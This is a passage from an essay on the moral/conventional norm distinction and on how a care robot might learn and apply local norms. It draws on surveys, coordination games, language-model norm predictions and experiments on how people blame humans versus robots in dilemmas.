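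If Fraser is right, a robot has to separate two effects an order can have. When the man says "look in her bag", he may be trying to waive the rule, which he perhaps cannot do. But his order may also be a sign that he knows something the robot does not, for instance that the visitor has just called from the garden for her glasses. In that case the rule does not apply, whether or not he has the authority to waive it.

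Quintelier and Fessler (2015), in *Confounds in Moral/Conventional Studies*, conceded that the original stories, which Fessler had helped to write, had this flaw. Their reply relied on a better-controlled experiment from *The case of the drunken sailor* (Quintelier, Fessler and De Smet, 2012). Both stories in that experiment take place in 2010 on a ship in international waters with an American crew, and the law that governs the ship allows officers to punish sailors by whipping them or withholding food. On one ship, the officers always whip and never withhold food, and everyone aboard has come to think whipping is appropriate. On the other ship, withholding food is the accepted punishment and whipping is not. In both stories, an officer gives a drunken sailor five lashes.

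Participants were significantly more likely to find the whipping permissible on the ship where it was customary. Both stories were set in the same period and both crews were used to harsh punishment, so it is harder to argue that only one crew needed whipping. The researchers asked participants to justify their answers and found no evidence that they had misread the question as being about what the ship's customs allowed, or that the stories differed morally in some hidden way.

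This answers Fraser well about time and place but less well about orders. The law permitted whipping in both stories and only the custom changed, so the experiment did not test the effect of an authority's permission. Fraser's suggestion that people defer to the Pentagon as an expert therefore remains a possible explanation of the commando results.

Quintelier and Fessler also argued that the experiments on Turiel's side were themselves confounded. Suppose an experimenter asks whether chewing gum would be wrong if the school had no rule against it. Removing the rule removes everything that made gum chewing a breach of convention. If the experimenter asks the same about hitting, participants probably imagine a school where the rule is missing but teachers and parents still object. If so, we can't tell from their answers whether they would condemn hitting in a place that fully accepts it. In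 the sailor experiment, people were more inclined to judge by custom when the story described more of it.

### Too few examples, and too similar

Theriault and Young, in *Not as distinct as you think* (2018), make a statistical objection that would apply even if the stories were perfectly chosen. If a hundred people prefer two Italian wines to two French ones, other people will probably prefer those two Italian wines too, but this doesn't show that people prefer Italian wine in general. Similarly, studies of moral judgement have usually averaged over a handful of transgressions, so their conclusions hold for those transgressions and not for morality in general. Researchers could fix this by treating the stories as a sample from a larger population, though nobody knows how to draw a random sample of moral wrongs.

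The familiar examples may also have been easy ones. Quintelier and Fessler point out that selfish violence is a form of cheating others almost everywhere, so every society has conventions against it. Many other harms exist only because of a local rule. On a road with a 50 mph limit, someone who drives faster endangers people who do not expect it and takes unfair advantage of drivers who obey. Speeding is therefore harmful and unfair, but the same speed becomes acceptable if the authorities visibly raise the limit to 70.

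Seriousness is another possible confound. Machery and Stich mention a 2002 conference paper by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker, who compared moral and conventional transgressions that children considered equally serious. The children no longer treated the two types differently when judging whether the wrongness depended on a rule or when giving reasons for their judgments. If this result is sound, part of the apparent difference between moral and conventional transgressions was a difference in seriousness.

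Shaun Nichols, a philosopher, found in 2002 that disgust could also disrupt the pattern. In one of his stories, a dinner guest called Bill spits into his glass of water before drinking it. Participants tended to think this wrong even if the hosts had said that anyone could spit in their food or drink. Nichols proposed that people treat a rule as more than a convention when breaking it arouses strong feeling. Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked whether Bill's action had negatively affected anyone. Of the participants, 71% said it had, and they were more likely to reject the hosts' permission, which couldn't stop the other diners from feeling sick.

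Researchers have also used the task to test whether someone understands morality. In 1995 James Blair reported that ten psychopathic offenders responded in the same way to moral and conventional transgressions, while ten other offenders distinguished between them. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues later tested 109 offenders with a modified task and found that psychopathy scores did not predict performance. So it would be rash to certify a robot as morally competent just because it sorted such stories correctly.

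### Whether the pattern holds across cultures

In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues compared Hindus living around a temple in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar with residents of a Chicago neighbourhood. They asked about a son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death, and about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week. The Americans saw nothing wrong in either case. The Indian participants considered both serious transgressions, and Shweder classified their answers as moral, although neither act seemed to harm anyone.

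Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the two groups disagreed about facts. The Hindu participants believed the son's meal would deny his father's soul salvation. They also believed fish would arouse the widow and might lead her to have sex, which would offend her dead husband's spirit and bring great suffering. On this reading, both groups condemned harm, but the Indian participants believed more acts were harmful.

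In 1993, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues tried to separate offense from harm by inventing offensive but harmless acts, such as a family eating their dog after a car has killed it, and asking participants whether anyone was hurt. People in Recife, a poor city in northern Brazil, were more likely than people in Philadelphia to treat the acts as moral wrongs, and social class made a bigger difference than city. But Haidt asked whether the culprit deserved punishment, not whether an authority could permit the act, so his results are weak evidence of whether participants thought the acts would be wrong regardless of authority. Turiel's colleagues reject the punishment question because people also punish breaches of convention.

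Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues avoided this problem in studies in Mongolia and China. They used questions close to Turiel's own and asked directly whether acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag or defecating in a Buddhist temple were harmful. Many acts that participants called harmless still produced the moral pattern. This is the best evidence that some communities consider certain harmless acts wrong regardless of what authorities say, but it comes from only two studies.

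Royzman and colleagues suggested in 2014 that careless reasoning explains some of the variation. To see that wearing pyjamas to work is wrong only by convention, a person has to imagine a society that has agreed to allow it. Americans who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that it would still be wrong there. The researchers speculated that this could account for Haidt's class difference, but they did not test the idea by comparing social classes.

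### What can be said for Turiel

Hindriks and Sauer (2020), in *The mark of the moral*, distinguish a strong and a weak version of Turiel's claim. In the strong version, a judgement is moral if and only if it has all four features: strong condemnation, authority independence, generality, and a justification in terms of harm or fairness. Participants in Nichols's experiment gave disgust as the reason for their judgement about Bill, so if that judgement was moral, the strong version is false. Orthodox Jewish children also separated authority independence from generality. They said that no authority could cancel certain religious rules, but they did not apply those rules to everyone.

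In the weak version, the features only tend to occur together, so a few exceptions don't refute it. The philosopher Victor Kumar defends the distinction this way, treating moral judgement as a natural kind, a category that science discovers, like water or gold. The defence is reasonable, but no one has said how many exceptions would be too many. In their survey, Machery and Stich consider the matter unsettled. Stich is hardly neutral, since he co-wrote the 2007 study, but to the survey's credit, its conclusion is milder than that study's "substantial skepticism".

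The most useful part of Turiel's theory for a robot may be the connection between harm and authority. After their experiments on disgust, Royzman, Robert Leeman and Jonathan Baron proposed that humans might have an inborn prohibition like Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which they summarise as "harm no human" even when another human commands it. Whether or not it is inborn, most of the data above fit their finding that people are less willing to accept an authority's permission when they believe somebody will suffer. The commando and spanking stories are exceptions, but in those stories the harm was supposed to achieve something.

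### What else could make a norm moral

According to Bicchieri, people follow a social norm only if others follow it and expect them to, but they follow a moral norm unconditionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Social Norms*, which she co-wrote, calls moral norms "internalized, unconditional imperatives". On this view, the same rule can be moral for one person and social for another. A man might leave other people's letters alone whatever anyone else did, while his nephew does so only because the family would be shocked if he read them.

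Following a rule unconditionally is not enough to make it a moral norm, since Bicchieri brushes her teeth whatever others do. People can also follow a rule unconditionally when it depends on authority. A soldier may obey every order regardless of what his comrades do, but what he must do depends entirely on who is in command. Even if a robot learned that the man's relatives follow a rule unconditionally, it could not tell from this whether he could waive the rule.

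Nicholas Southwood, who co-wrote *Explaining Norms*, instead distinguishes moral from conventional judgements by people's reasons for them. In *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2011), he argues that a conventional judgement rests at least partly on a practice of the judge's own group, while a moral judgement does not. W. A. Edmundson, reviewing the article for the online law journal Jotwell, gives the example of passing the port to the right. Someone who thinks this is wrong will, if pressed, say that it is not how we do it here, but nobody would give that as the reason why rape is wrong.

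A practice can still play a part in a moral judgement if it only activates a principle that does not depend on it. For example, the principle "Do not endanger people" does not come from the highway code, but the speed limit helps determine which speeds are dangerous. Southwood's test handles such cases better than Turiel's, but it requires an observer to find out what people have in mind, which they do not always know themselves. Edmundson wonders about a university don who justifies the port rule by some grand general value and never mentions the custom. Southwood would reply that the don has left out that the practice is his own and that he is attached to it.

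Hindriks and Sauer call a norm moral if it is justifiable to everyone. They put norms of disgust and group loyalty into a third category, the ethical, between morality and convention. A household's religious food rules would probably belong there, because the head of the household could not cancel them but they would not bind a guest of another faith. This category helps a robot that serves a mixed household, but Hindriks and Sauer admit that people disagree about which norms are justifiable to everyone.

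There may also be no sharp boundary between moral norms and conventions. Theriault and Young had participants rate claims on separate scales for how far each was about facts, preferences and morality. Participants rated the moral claims as more like preferences than facts. Theriault and Young suggest that moral claims lie along a spectrum, with "murder is wrong" seeming more objective than "eating meat is wrong". However, their evidence concerns objectivity, and someone could consider kindness a matter of preference and still deny that a head teacher can authorise cruelty.

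There may be no unified class of moral norms. Philosophers spent decades proposing features that distinguish moral norms, such as being universal, overriding all other considerations, or carrying guilt and blame, but reached no consensus. Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction* (2023), doubts that moral judgement is a distinctive kind of judgement. According to *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, the borders of moral thinking seem to reflect researchers' interests more than any division in nature, and many researchers have turned to studying norms in general. Machery and Stich do not go this far, but they find no version of Turiel's task that reliably picks out moral judgements.

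A robot needs to know who, if anyone, could make an act acceptable by permitting it. It can ask this about each rule separately, without labeling the rule moral or conventional. Turiel's authority question remains useful here, even if the answers to his other questions sometimes suggest a different classification.

### Three orders

In the man's house, everyone takes off their shoes at the door. The robot wears rubber overshoes in the garden, and he tells it to come in with them on. The shoe rule is a convention by Turiel's test, because the man could drop it, other households manage without it, and the reason for it is custom and a clean floor. Southwood's test gives the same result, so the man's order waives the rule. The criticisms hardly affect this verdict, since they mostly concern harmful acts, and Quintelier and Fessler accept that some acts are wrong only by convention. The verdict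 would change if the man's sister had to scrub the floor afterwards or prayed on the carpet, because he would then be giving permission on her behalf, like the hosts who allowed spitting.

Next, the man tells the robot to take a private letter from the visitor's bag and read it to him. Turiel would count this as a violation of her rights. The man cannot authorise it, but she can. The standard authority question covers permission from teachers and other officials, but not from the person the rule protects. A robot that took "authority independent" to mean that nobody's permission matters would refuse to read the letter even when its owner asked. Customs also help determine that a sealed envelope is private and a postcard on the fridge is not, but on Southwood's view they only activate a principle about respecting other people.

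None of the experiments described here used a private letter, so there is no direct evidence about how people would answer. People may well accept that prison officers read inmates' post, just as many accepted the commando training. The verdict against the man still holds, because it does not depend on whether the norm is moral. Even if the privacy of letters were a pure convention, it would still be the visitor's to waive, not her host's.

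Finally, he tells the robot to strike the visitor. Unprovoked hitting is Turiel's clearest example of a moral wrong, but people do sometimes judge that an authority can make a blow acceptable. In the 2007 survey, 44% accepted spanking and 52% accepted hitting when nobody had forbidden it. However, the spanking teacher had a principal's permission and was disciplining a child, while the man holds no position that entitles him to have people hit, and the blow would serve no purpose. Neither side in the dispute has produced a case in which a host's order alone makes it acceptable to hit a guest, so the robot would still be wrong to hit the visitor. If a boxer in a gym tells a robot to hit her so that she can practise her guard, her order does make the blow acceptable, because she is the one being hit.

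## Finding out which norms hold in a given setting

The developers of the man's robot need to find out whether the people around him hold one another to a rule about guests' bags. They can survey people before installing the robot, or have a language model predict the answers, and the robot can keep learning once it is in the house. With any of these methods, someone must first decide whose norms to look for.

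### Choosing the community

In Malle, Rosen and colleagues' procedure for teaching norms to robots, developers define the community in which the robot will work, and its role there, before they look for any norms. For a robot nurse's assistant, they would then combine experiments with nursing textbooks, hospital manuals and interviews to identify the norms.

Even people at the same firm can have different norms. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, mention a study in which Burks and Krupka compared financial advisers with their supervisors. The two groups differed about how advisers should behave towards clients, and job dissatisfaction tended to be higher where their views did not match. A robot that learned only from the supervisors would get some of the advisers' norms wrong.

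The groups whose norms might apply to the care robot include the household, the man's wider family, the home-care profession and the country. The household is closest to the situation, but it may have only one member, and the visitor does not belong to it. Professional carers probably have explicit rules about clients' belongings, and these may be stricter than a family's. A national survey can include enough people to give reliable numbers, but its averages don't show the customs of particular families.

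No measurement can settle which group to survey, because that choice partly determines whose expectations the robot will respect. A household can reasonably decide for itself whether to wear shoes indoors. But when an act affects an outsider, there is a good case for surveying a community that includes people like her.

### Asking people to list norms

Developers who do not yet know what to ask can show people a place and have them write down its norms. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) did this with 119 online participants and pictures of eight public places, including a library, a restaurant, a beach and a cave. Each participant saw four pictures. A sentence before each picture gave them a role, such as farm worker, because norms can differ by role, as they do for waiters and customers in a restaurant. They then had up to a minute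 to type what they were supposed to do there, what they were allowed to do, or what they were not allowed to do. Each participant answered only one of these questions.

In a second experiment, 322 people saw the same pictures, each paired with 14 actions, and answered yes or no to a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" Half the actions came from the norms people had most often listed for that place, and half came from the lists for other places.

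| | Prescriptions | Permissions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norms listed per place | 6.37 | 7.03 | 4.95 |
| Average share of people who listed each of the top ten norms | 37% | 38% | 27% |
| Top-ten norms that appeared for one place only | 87.5% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| "Yes" to norms from the same place | 95% | 98% | 83% |
| "Yes" to norms from other places | 51% | 65% | 68% |
| Time to say "yes", same place | 1.09 s | 1.10 s | 1.52 s |
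| Time to say "yes", other places | 1.33 s | 1.32 s | 1.37 s |

People listed more prescriptions than prohibitions, agreed on them more and tied them more closely to particular places. They were also about a quarter of a second faster to recognise a prescription that belonged to the place in the picture than one that did not. Prohibitions showed no such advantage. People were even slower to recognise the ones that belonged, although the researchers suspect that this reversal was a fluke. The overall difference between prescriptions and prohibitions was the same when "forbidden" replaced "not allowed", which suggests that it did not arise because the negation in "not allowed" slowed people down.

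Malle, Austerweil and colleagues explain the difference by the purpose of each kind of norm. Seeing a library reminds people what they should do there. Also recalling everything they must not do would be wasteful, since most of those actions would never occur to anybody. Some beaches need an explicit rule about nudity, for example, but none needs one about murder. People therefore seem to retrieve a prohibition only when they consider the action it forbids.

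The two experiments gave different results on how specific norms are to a place. In the listing experiment, nearly nine in ten of the top prescriptions were specific to one place, yet in the second experiment people accepted about half of the prescriptions taken from other places. A norm can apply in a place without coming to mind there. The eight places were very different, and all were public because the researchers expected public places to have the most widely shared norms. People may agree less about the norms for a private hall with a guest's bag on a chair.

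Listing is a good way to find out what a robot should do in a place, but a poor way to find out what it must not do. Few people who saw a picture of the hall would write "don't open the bag", though many would probably agree with it if asked. To find the prohibitions, developers would do better to go through the actions the robot can perform and ask people about each one.

### Asking about expectations

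Once developers have a candidate rule, such as one against looking in guests' bags, they can ask people at least three questions. The first is whether they think it is wrong to look in a guest's bag. The second is how many out of 100 people like them leave guests' bags alone, which measures empirical expectations. The third is how many of those 100 think one ought to leave them alone, which measures normative expectations.

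Suppose 90% of the man's neighbours say looking is wrong but guess, on average, that only 60% would agree. The neighbours have a norm, but they underestimate how many people support it. To detect this, a survey would need to ask people both for their own opinion and for their estimate of how many others share it.

Answers about behaviour and about approval will often agree, so how common an act is gives a reasonable first guess at whether people approve of it. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which covers 150 combinations of an act and a situation, such as laughing at a funeral. The correlation between how common and how appropriate people thought these acts were was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match.

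Individuals are not very good at estimating what a population thinks. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates from 320 people with average American ratings of 555 everyday scenarios. The participants were asked to estimate an average, but they often gave extreme answers, as if each act were simply right or wrong. Different people made different mistakes, so averaging their estimates cancelled out much of the error. Averaging does not help when everyone is wrong in the same direction, as the landlords in Dawes's example were about unmarried couples.

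### Paying people to match one another

Survey respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly or by giving the answer that makes them look good. The economists Krupka and Weber devised a game that pays people to report the group's view. Participants read about a situation and rate each available action as very socially inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. The experimenter then picks one action at random and pays a bonus ($5 at one site, $10 at another) to everyone whose rating of that action matches the most common rating in the session.

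This is a coordination game, since any of the four ratings would win if enough people chose it. Participants cannot confer, so they need a shared clue, and the method assumes that they will use the norm. The researchers left out a neutral rating because people might have settled on it for reasons unrelated to the norm.

Suppose ten of the man's neighbours rate "the host looks through a guest's bag out of curiosity", with a $5 bonus for choosing the most common rating. One of them, Clara, sees no harm in it and would call it "somewhat appropriate". But she thinks there is a 70% chance that the most common rating will be "very inappropriate", a 25% chance that it will be "somewhat inappropriate", and a 5% chance that it will be "somewhat appropriate". Giving her own opinion would earn her 25 cents on average, while answering "very inappropriate" would earn her $3.50. So she does best to report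 what she expects the others to say.

Krupka and Weber score the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. If six neighbours choose "very inappropriate", three "somewhat inappropriate" and one "somewhat appropriate", the norm's score is

(6 × (−1) + 3 × (−1/3) + 1 × 1/3) ÷ 10 ≈ −0.67

and the six who chose "very inappropriate" win the bonus.

In the original experiment, 199 people rated choices in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide $10 and the other has no say. In one version, the decider starts with all the money and may give some away. In the other, both players start with $5 and the decider may give or take. Keeping $8 scored −0.44 when the decider gave $2, and −0.67 when the decider took $3. The final split was the same, so people were judging the action and not only its result.

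The researchers then tested whether the ratings could predict the choices of other people, who had not taken part in the rating game. They assumed that the value of an action *a* to a person is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

where π(a) is the money the action brings, V is how much the person values that money, N(a) is the action's score in the rating game, and γ is how much the person cares about complying with norms. Across several dictator experiments, people were willing to give up about $5 to do something appropriate instead of something inappropriate. Differences in the ratings explained almost all of the surprising changes in behaviour between versions of the game.

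*Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) found that ratings were stable across deciders, recipients and people with nothing at stake. If this carries over to everyday life, the man and his visitor would describe the norm about bags in much the same way, even though he wants to look and she would rather he didn't. Researchers can also vary who performs the action. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used similar ratings and found that people considered most divisions less appropriate when a language model chose them on someone's behalf than when a human did.

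A robot that stored only the average score would lose important information about how much people disagree. In the standard dictator game, giving away $4 and giving away all $10 had similar averages, 0.14 and 0.18. But 61% of participants called giving $4 somewhat appropriate, while opinion about giving everything was sharply split, with 43% calling it very appropriate and 26% very inappropriate.

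The game also measures only what people expect others to say. At the firm where everyone stays until seven, it would detect a norm of staying late that nobody privately supports. It does not measure how many people comply. It also needs a fairly large group, because the most common answer among three relatives would mean little.

### Language models as a substitute for surveys

Surveys are slow, and nobody can run one for every action in every setting. Developers could instead ask a language model to predict how people would answer. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 555 scenarios, combining 37 behaviours with 15 situations. A sample of 555 Americans had rated how appropriate the scenarios were from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each. The models predicted the average rating for each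 scenario, and the researchers counted how many of the 555 people were further from the averages than each model was. The table gives the results with the models' answers rounded to whole numbers, since people could only give whole numbers.

| Model | Average error (points) | Share of people it beat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.75 | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.88 | 97.8% |
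| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 96.0% |

This comparison favours the models, because people gave their own opinions while the models estimated the average. A participant who knew that others disapprove of kissing at the movies, but did not mind it, would have counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that such a rating is largely a person's report of a shared standard. The experiment by Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues avoids the problem by having both the people and the six models estimate the average, and the models still clearly outperformed the average person. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) attributes such results partly to the models' estimates varying less than individual people's do, and does not claim that the models have anything like lived experience.

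The models' mistakes follow a pattern. People rated reading in church at 6.43, but GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. Participants were probably thinking of hymns and scripture, while GPT-4.5 may have based its prediction on something like reading a novel. All four models underestimated how acceptable people find mumbling at the movies, perhaps because they did not account for it being the polite way to talk in a cinema. They overestimated how acceptable people find kissing there.

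Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so averaging their answers improves accuracy little. People make different mistakes from models, and Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues got their best estimates by combining answers from both. Developers could therefore have a model draft the norms and then ask people from the community to correct them.

*Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* points out that ratings like these capture only the injunctive side of a norm. Also, none of the 555 scenarios involves another person's belongings, so a high score is only indirect evidence that a model would be right about the bag.

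### Norms across countries

The Global Study of Everyday Norms surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies in 2023 and 2024. They rated 15 behaviours in 10 situations on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Societies ranked the 150 combinations similarly, and Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues describe the differences between societies as relatively small. Societies that put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that people consider vulgar, but they were stricter about inconsiderate behaviour.

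People in the study also said what someone who disapproved of an act would object to. Whether they saw an act as vulgar depended mostly on the act itself. The situation explained only 9% of the variation, compared with 60% for inconsiderateness and 79% for whether an act made no sense. A robot can therefore apply what it knows about vulgarity fairly safely in different settings, but it has to learn in each one what would disturb people there.

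Norms also change. The researchers compared their results with a survey from 2000 to 2003. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22 societies compared, and flirting less acceptable in most of them. If a robot kept the same list of norms for decades, the list would slowly become inaccurate.

The samples were not nationally representative. At least 55% of participants were students and the average age was 27, so the samples included few people of the man's own generation. However, where the researchers could compare their samples with representative surveys, on religious belief and on attitudes to divorce, abortion and homosexuality, the differences between countries were similar in both.

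Language models do much worse at predicting these differences than at predicting American averages. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average rating of every scenario in each of the 90 societies. The predicted ratings varied across societies less than half as much as the survey ratings did. The models were also poor at predicting which societies would be stricter about a given act. The correlation between predictions and survey results across societies averaged 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model. It was higher for kissing and flirting and lower for ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper.

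The poor results across countries are compatible with the good results in the United States. People everywhere treat a funeral differently from a party, so a model that reproduces the worldwide pattern will do fairly well in any one country even if it misses what is distinctive about that country. Errors were larger for less developed societies, but most of that gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

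Asking in the local language helped only modestly. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own predictions for the United States. Developers who don't specify a country may therefore get a model's predictions of American norms.

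Models have similar trouble with moral norms. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 nations with surveys of 90,802 people. The models were more accurate about Western societies and stereotyped other societies, especially those in the Middle East.

### Learning in the house

The robot has to learn some norms in the house, because no survey will cover them. For example, the man's sister keeps her letters in the kitchen drawer and wants everybody to leave them alone. Malle, Bello and Scheutz identify four kinds of evidence the robot could use: what people tell it, what they do, the good and bad consequences of their actions, and how others react.

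Instruction is the most direct way for a robot to learn norms, but people seldom state their norms, and when they do, they leave out the conditions. If a host says "don't touch my guests' things", the robot still has to work out whether it may hang up a guest's coat.

A newcomer can watch other people in a cafeteria to learn whether to clear their own dishes. But watching alone does not distinguish norms from widespread preferences, such as eating ice cream at the beach. One sign of a norm is that people behave alike. They queue for the ice cream in much the same way but eat it in many different ways. Another sign is that people give up something they want for the benefit of others. Everyone in the queue would rather be served at once, but they wait, which benefits the people ahead of them.

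Observation is a poor way to learn prohibitions, because when people obey one there is usually nothing to see. Suppose the robot has been present at 50 visits and nobody has ever opened a guest's bag. A prohibition would explain this, but if there were none and people were curious enough to look only 2% of the time, the chance of 50 visits without a search would still be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If we assume nobody would search under a prohibition, the 50 visits multiply the odds that there is one by only about 2.7. If people would otherwise look half the time, just five visits without a search would multiply the odds by 32. So the robot can learn from what people don't do only if it knows how much they would like to do it. According to Malle, Bello and Scheutz, no algorithm in 2019 could use such forgone benefits.

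Disapproval reveals prohibitions more clearly. If the sister scolds the man for opening her letters, the robot learns that there is a rule, and her tone suggests how strong it is. But somebody has to break the rule first, and people express less disapproval where most people comply, so the robot would learn least in the households that follow the rules best. The robot could try things and see who objects, but then it would have to break rules to discover them. Praise doesn't solve this problem, because people rarely praise anyone for merely doing what they should.

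Some programs learn how to behave by imitation or reward without representing any rules. Such a program, observing a classroom, might classify the teacher as breaking the norms the pupils follow, because it does not represent how norms can depend on a person's role. It also could not explain its behaviour by citing a norm, or detect a conflict between two norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz mention newer algorithms that extract explicit norms from behaviour, but still recommend giving a robot a starting set of norms and letting it revise them through instruction, observation, reactions and requests for advice.

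### Teaching and asking

Malle, Rosen and colleagues turned this recommendation into a training procedure. It starts with a norm base built from the norms that people list and recognise, which records how strongly each context requires or forbids each action. The robot then plays a Norm Learning Game with people from the community where it will work. A teacher might tell the robot that it is at a hospital's front desk and that the supervising nurse wants Ms Jones's medication taken to her room. The robot proposes a series of actions and the teacher corrects them.

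The teacher can correct the robot when it misunderstands the context, leaves out a norm, or gives a norm the wrong strength. For example, the robot may know that it should be quiet in a patient's room but not that it should announce itself when it brings medication. The game takes place in text or virtual reality, so the robot can propose something forbidden without hurting anyone, and can learn prohibitions that it would never see anybody break. Teachers may still forget to mention some prohibitions, since people think of prescriptions more readily.

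The results in the 2020 chapter come from early versions of the listing and recognition experiments with people. They show that developers could collect a starting norm base, but not that a robot trained in this way behaves better, because the researchers had not yet run a full test.

A robot in the house can also ask people what the local norms are. The NormGym results suggest that this could help a great deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol usually followed a norm once the researchers had told it the norm. The answer will depend on when and whom the robot asks. If it waits until the man has ordered it to look in the bag and then asks him whether people here look in guests' bags, he has an obvious reason to say yes. It would learn more by asking him on a day when no visitor is expected, and by also asking his sister and the friends who come for tea.

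## Whether norms for people apply to robots

If the man's sister and friends all tell the robot that nobody here looks in a guest's bag, they have described a norm for people. Experiments can show whether they would hold a robot to it too, but not whether the robot ought to follow a norm because a community holds it.

### The runaway mine train

In 2015, Malle, Scheutz, Arnold, Voiklis and Cusimano published the first comparison of people's moral judgements about humans and robots in the same situation. They adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Their version takes place in a coal mine, where a robot could plausibly do a human's job.

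Participants read about either a repairman or an advanced repair robot inspecting the rail system. The repairman or robot notices four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train continues, it will hit a wall and kill all four. Switching it onto a side rail would save them but kill a miner who is working there with a headset on. Some participants then learned that the repairman or robot switched the train, and others learned that the train was not switched.

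The two online experiments had 316 participants in total. In the first, participants said whether switching the train was morally permissible, and 73.5% said it was for the robot, compared with 65.4% for the repairman. In the second, they said whether the decision was morally wrong. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how much blame the repairman or robot deserved. Scheutz and Malle, in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, later summarised the results for wrongness and blame:

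| | Repairman | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Said switching was wrong | 49% | 13% |
| Said not switching was wrong | 15% | 30% |
| Average blame for switching | 60 | 40 |
| Average blame for not switching | 12 | 29 |

Participants blamed the repairman five times as much for switching the train as for leaving it alone, but blamed the robot nearly equally for either choice. The researchers concluded that people apply different norms to robots and expect robots more than humans to sacrifice one person for the good of many.

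The wrongness figures support this conclusion much better than the permissibility figures do. The eight-point gap in permissibility could easily be chance. Some of the same researchers reanalysed the data in 2021 and found that a gap at least that large would occur about 36% of the time even if people judged robots and humans alike. The gap in wrongness was far larger, but Scheutz and Malle noticed a flaw in the story participants read. Readers could take the single miner's death either as a side effect of saving the others or as the means of saving them, and participants may have read it one way for the repairman and the other way for the robot.

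### Later experiments

Scheutz and Malle removed the ambiguity with a new story in which the miner's death is a means of saving the train, which is saved only because hitting him slows it down. Among 199 participants, 36% thought it wrong to direct the train at him and 16% thought it wrong not to. Average blame was 41.6 for acting and 21.5 for not acting. Neither the judgments of wrongness nor the blame ratings differed by whether a human or a robot made the decision.

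Participants then judged the other agent in the same situation. When they judged the repairman first, 14% said he was wrong to do nothing, compared with 35% when they had already judged a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle speculate that the comparison made his inaction look like the passivity of a machine. If so, people's standards for humans and robots are not independent, and a survey that asks about both could get different answers from one that asks about robots alone.

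Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, extended this research to Japan. Their first experiment gave the original mine story to 503 Japanese participants. Their second, run in Japan and the United States at the same time, used a grimmer version in which opening a chute stops the train but drops a worker onto the tracks. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave the mine story to 1,002 American adults. The table shows the share of participants in each experiment who considered the sacrifice permissible.

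| Experiment | Human | Robot | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, United States, switch | 65.4% | 73.5% | No |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan, switch | 54.8% | 64.7% | Yes |
| Komatsu and colleagues, United States, chute | 56.8% | 54.8% | No |
| Komatsu and colleagues, Japan, chute | 39.7% | 50.6% | Yes |
| Chen and Xie, United States, switch | 71.1% | 71.1% | No |

Americans therefore seem to apply much the same norm to people and robots, while Japanese participants allow a robot somewhat more than a person. Komatsu and colleagues had predicted the Japanese result. People in Japan tend to keep the same relationships for life, which may make them more reluctant to let one person sacrifice another, but this reluctance does not obviously extend to robots. The experiments did not test that explanation directly.

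Blame follows a different pattern. In the chute experiment, participants from both countries together gave the human a blame rating of 41.2 and the robot 42.4 for opening the chute, compared with 14.3 and 23.7 for leaving it shut. The experiment thus did not reproduce the original finding that people blame a human more for acting, but it did reproduce the finding that they blame a robot more for not acting. The American sample alone showed no significant gap, perhaps because it was smaller. The gap was clearest among participants who had called the sacrifice permissible and then learned that it did not happen. In both countries, these participants blamed the robot almost 17 points more than the human. According to Chen and Xie, Malle and colleagues reached the same overall conclusion in 2025 after thirteen studies, finding that people apply similar norms to humans and robots in these dilemmas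 but blame humans less for not acting.

Other researchers have found smaller differences or none. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* reviews the conflicting results and adds three experiments. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants in the first experiment blamed an AI more than a human whichever decision the agent made, but their judgments of permissibility and wrongness did not differ between the two. In the second, participants condemned pushing someone off a bridge to save five others as much when a human did it as when an AI did. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found that participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was a human or a machine. When both were involved, more blame for one meant less for the other.

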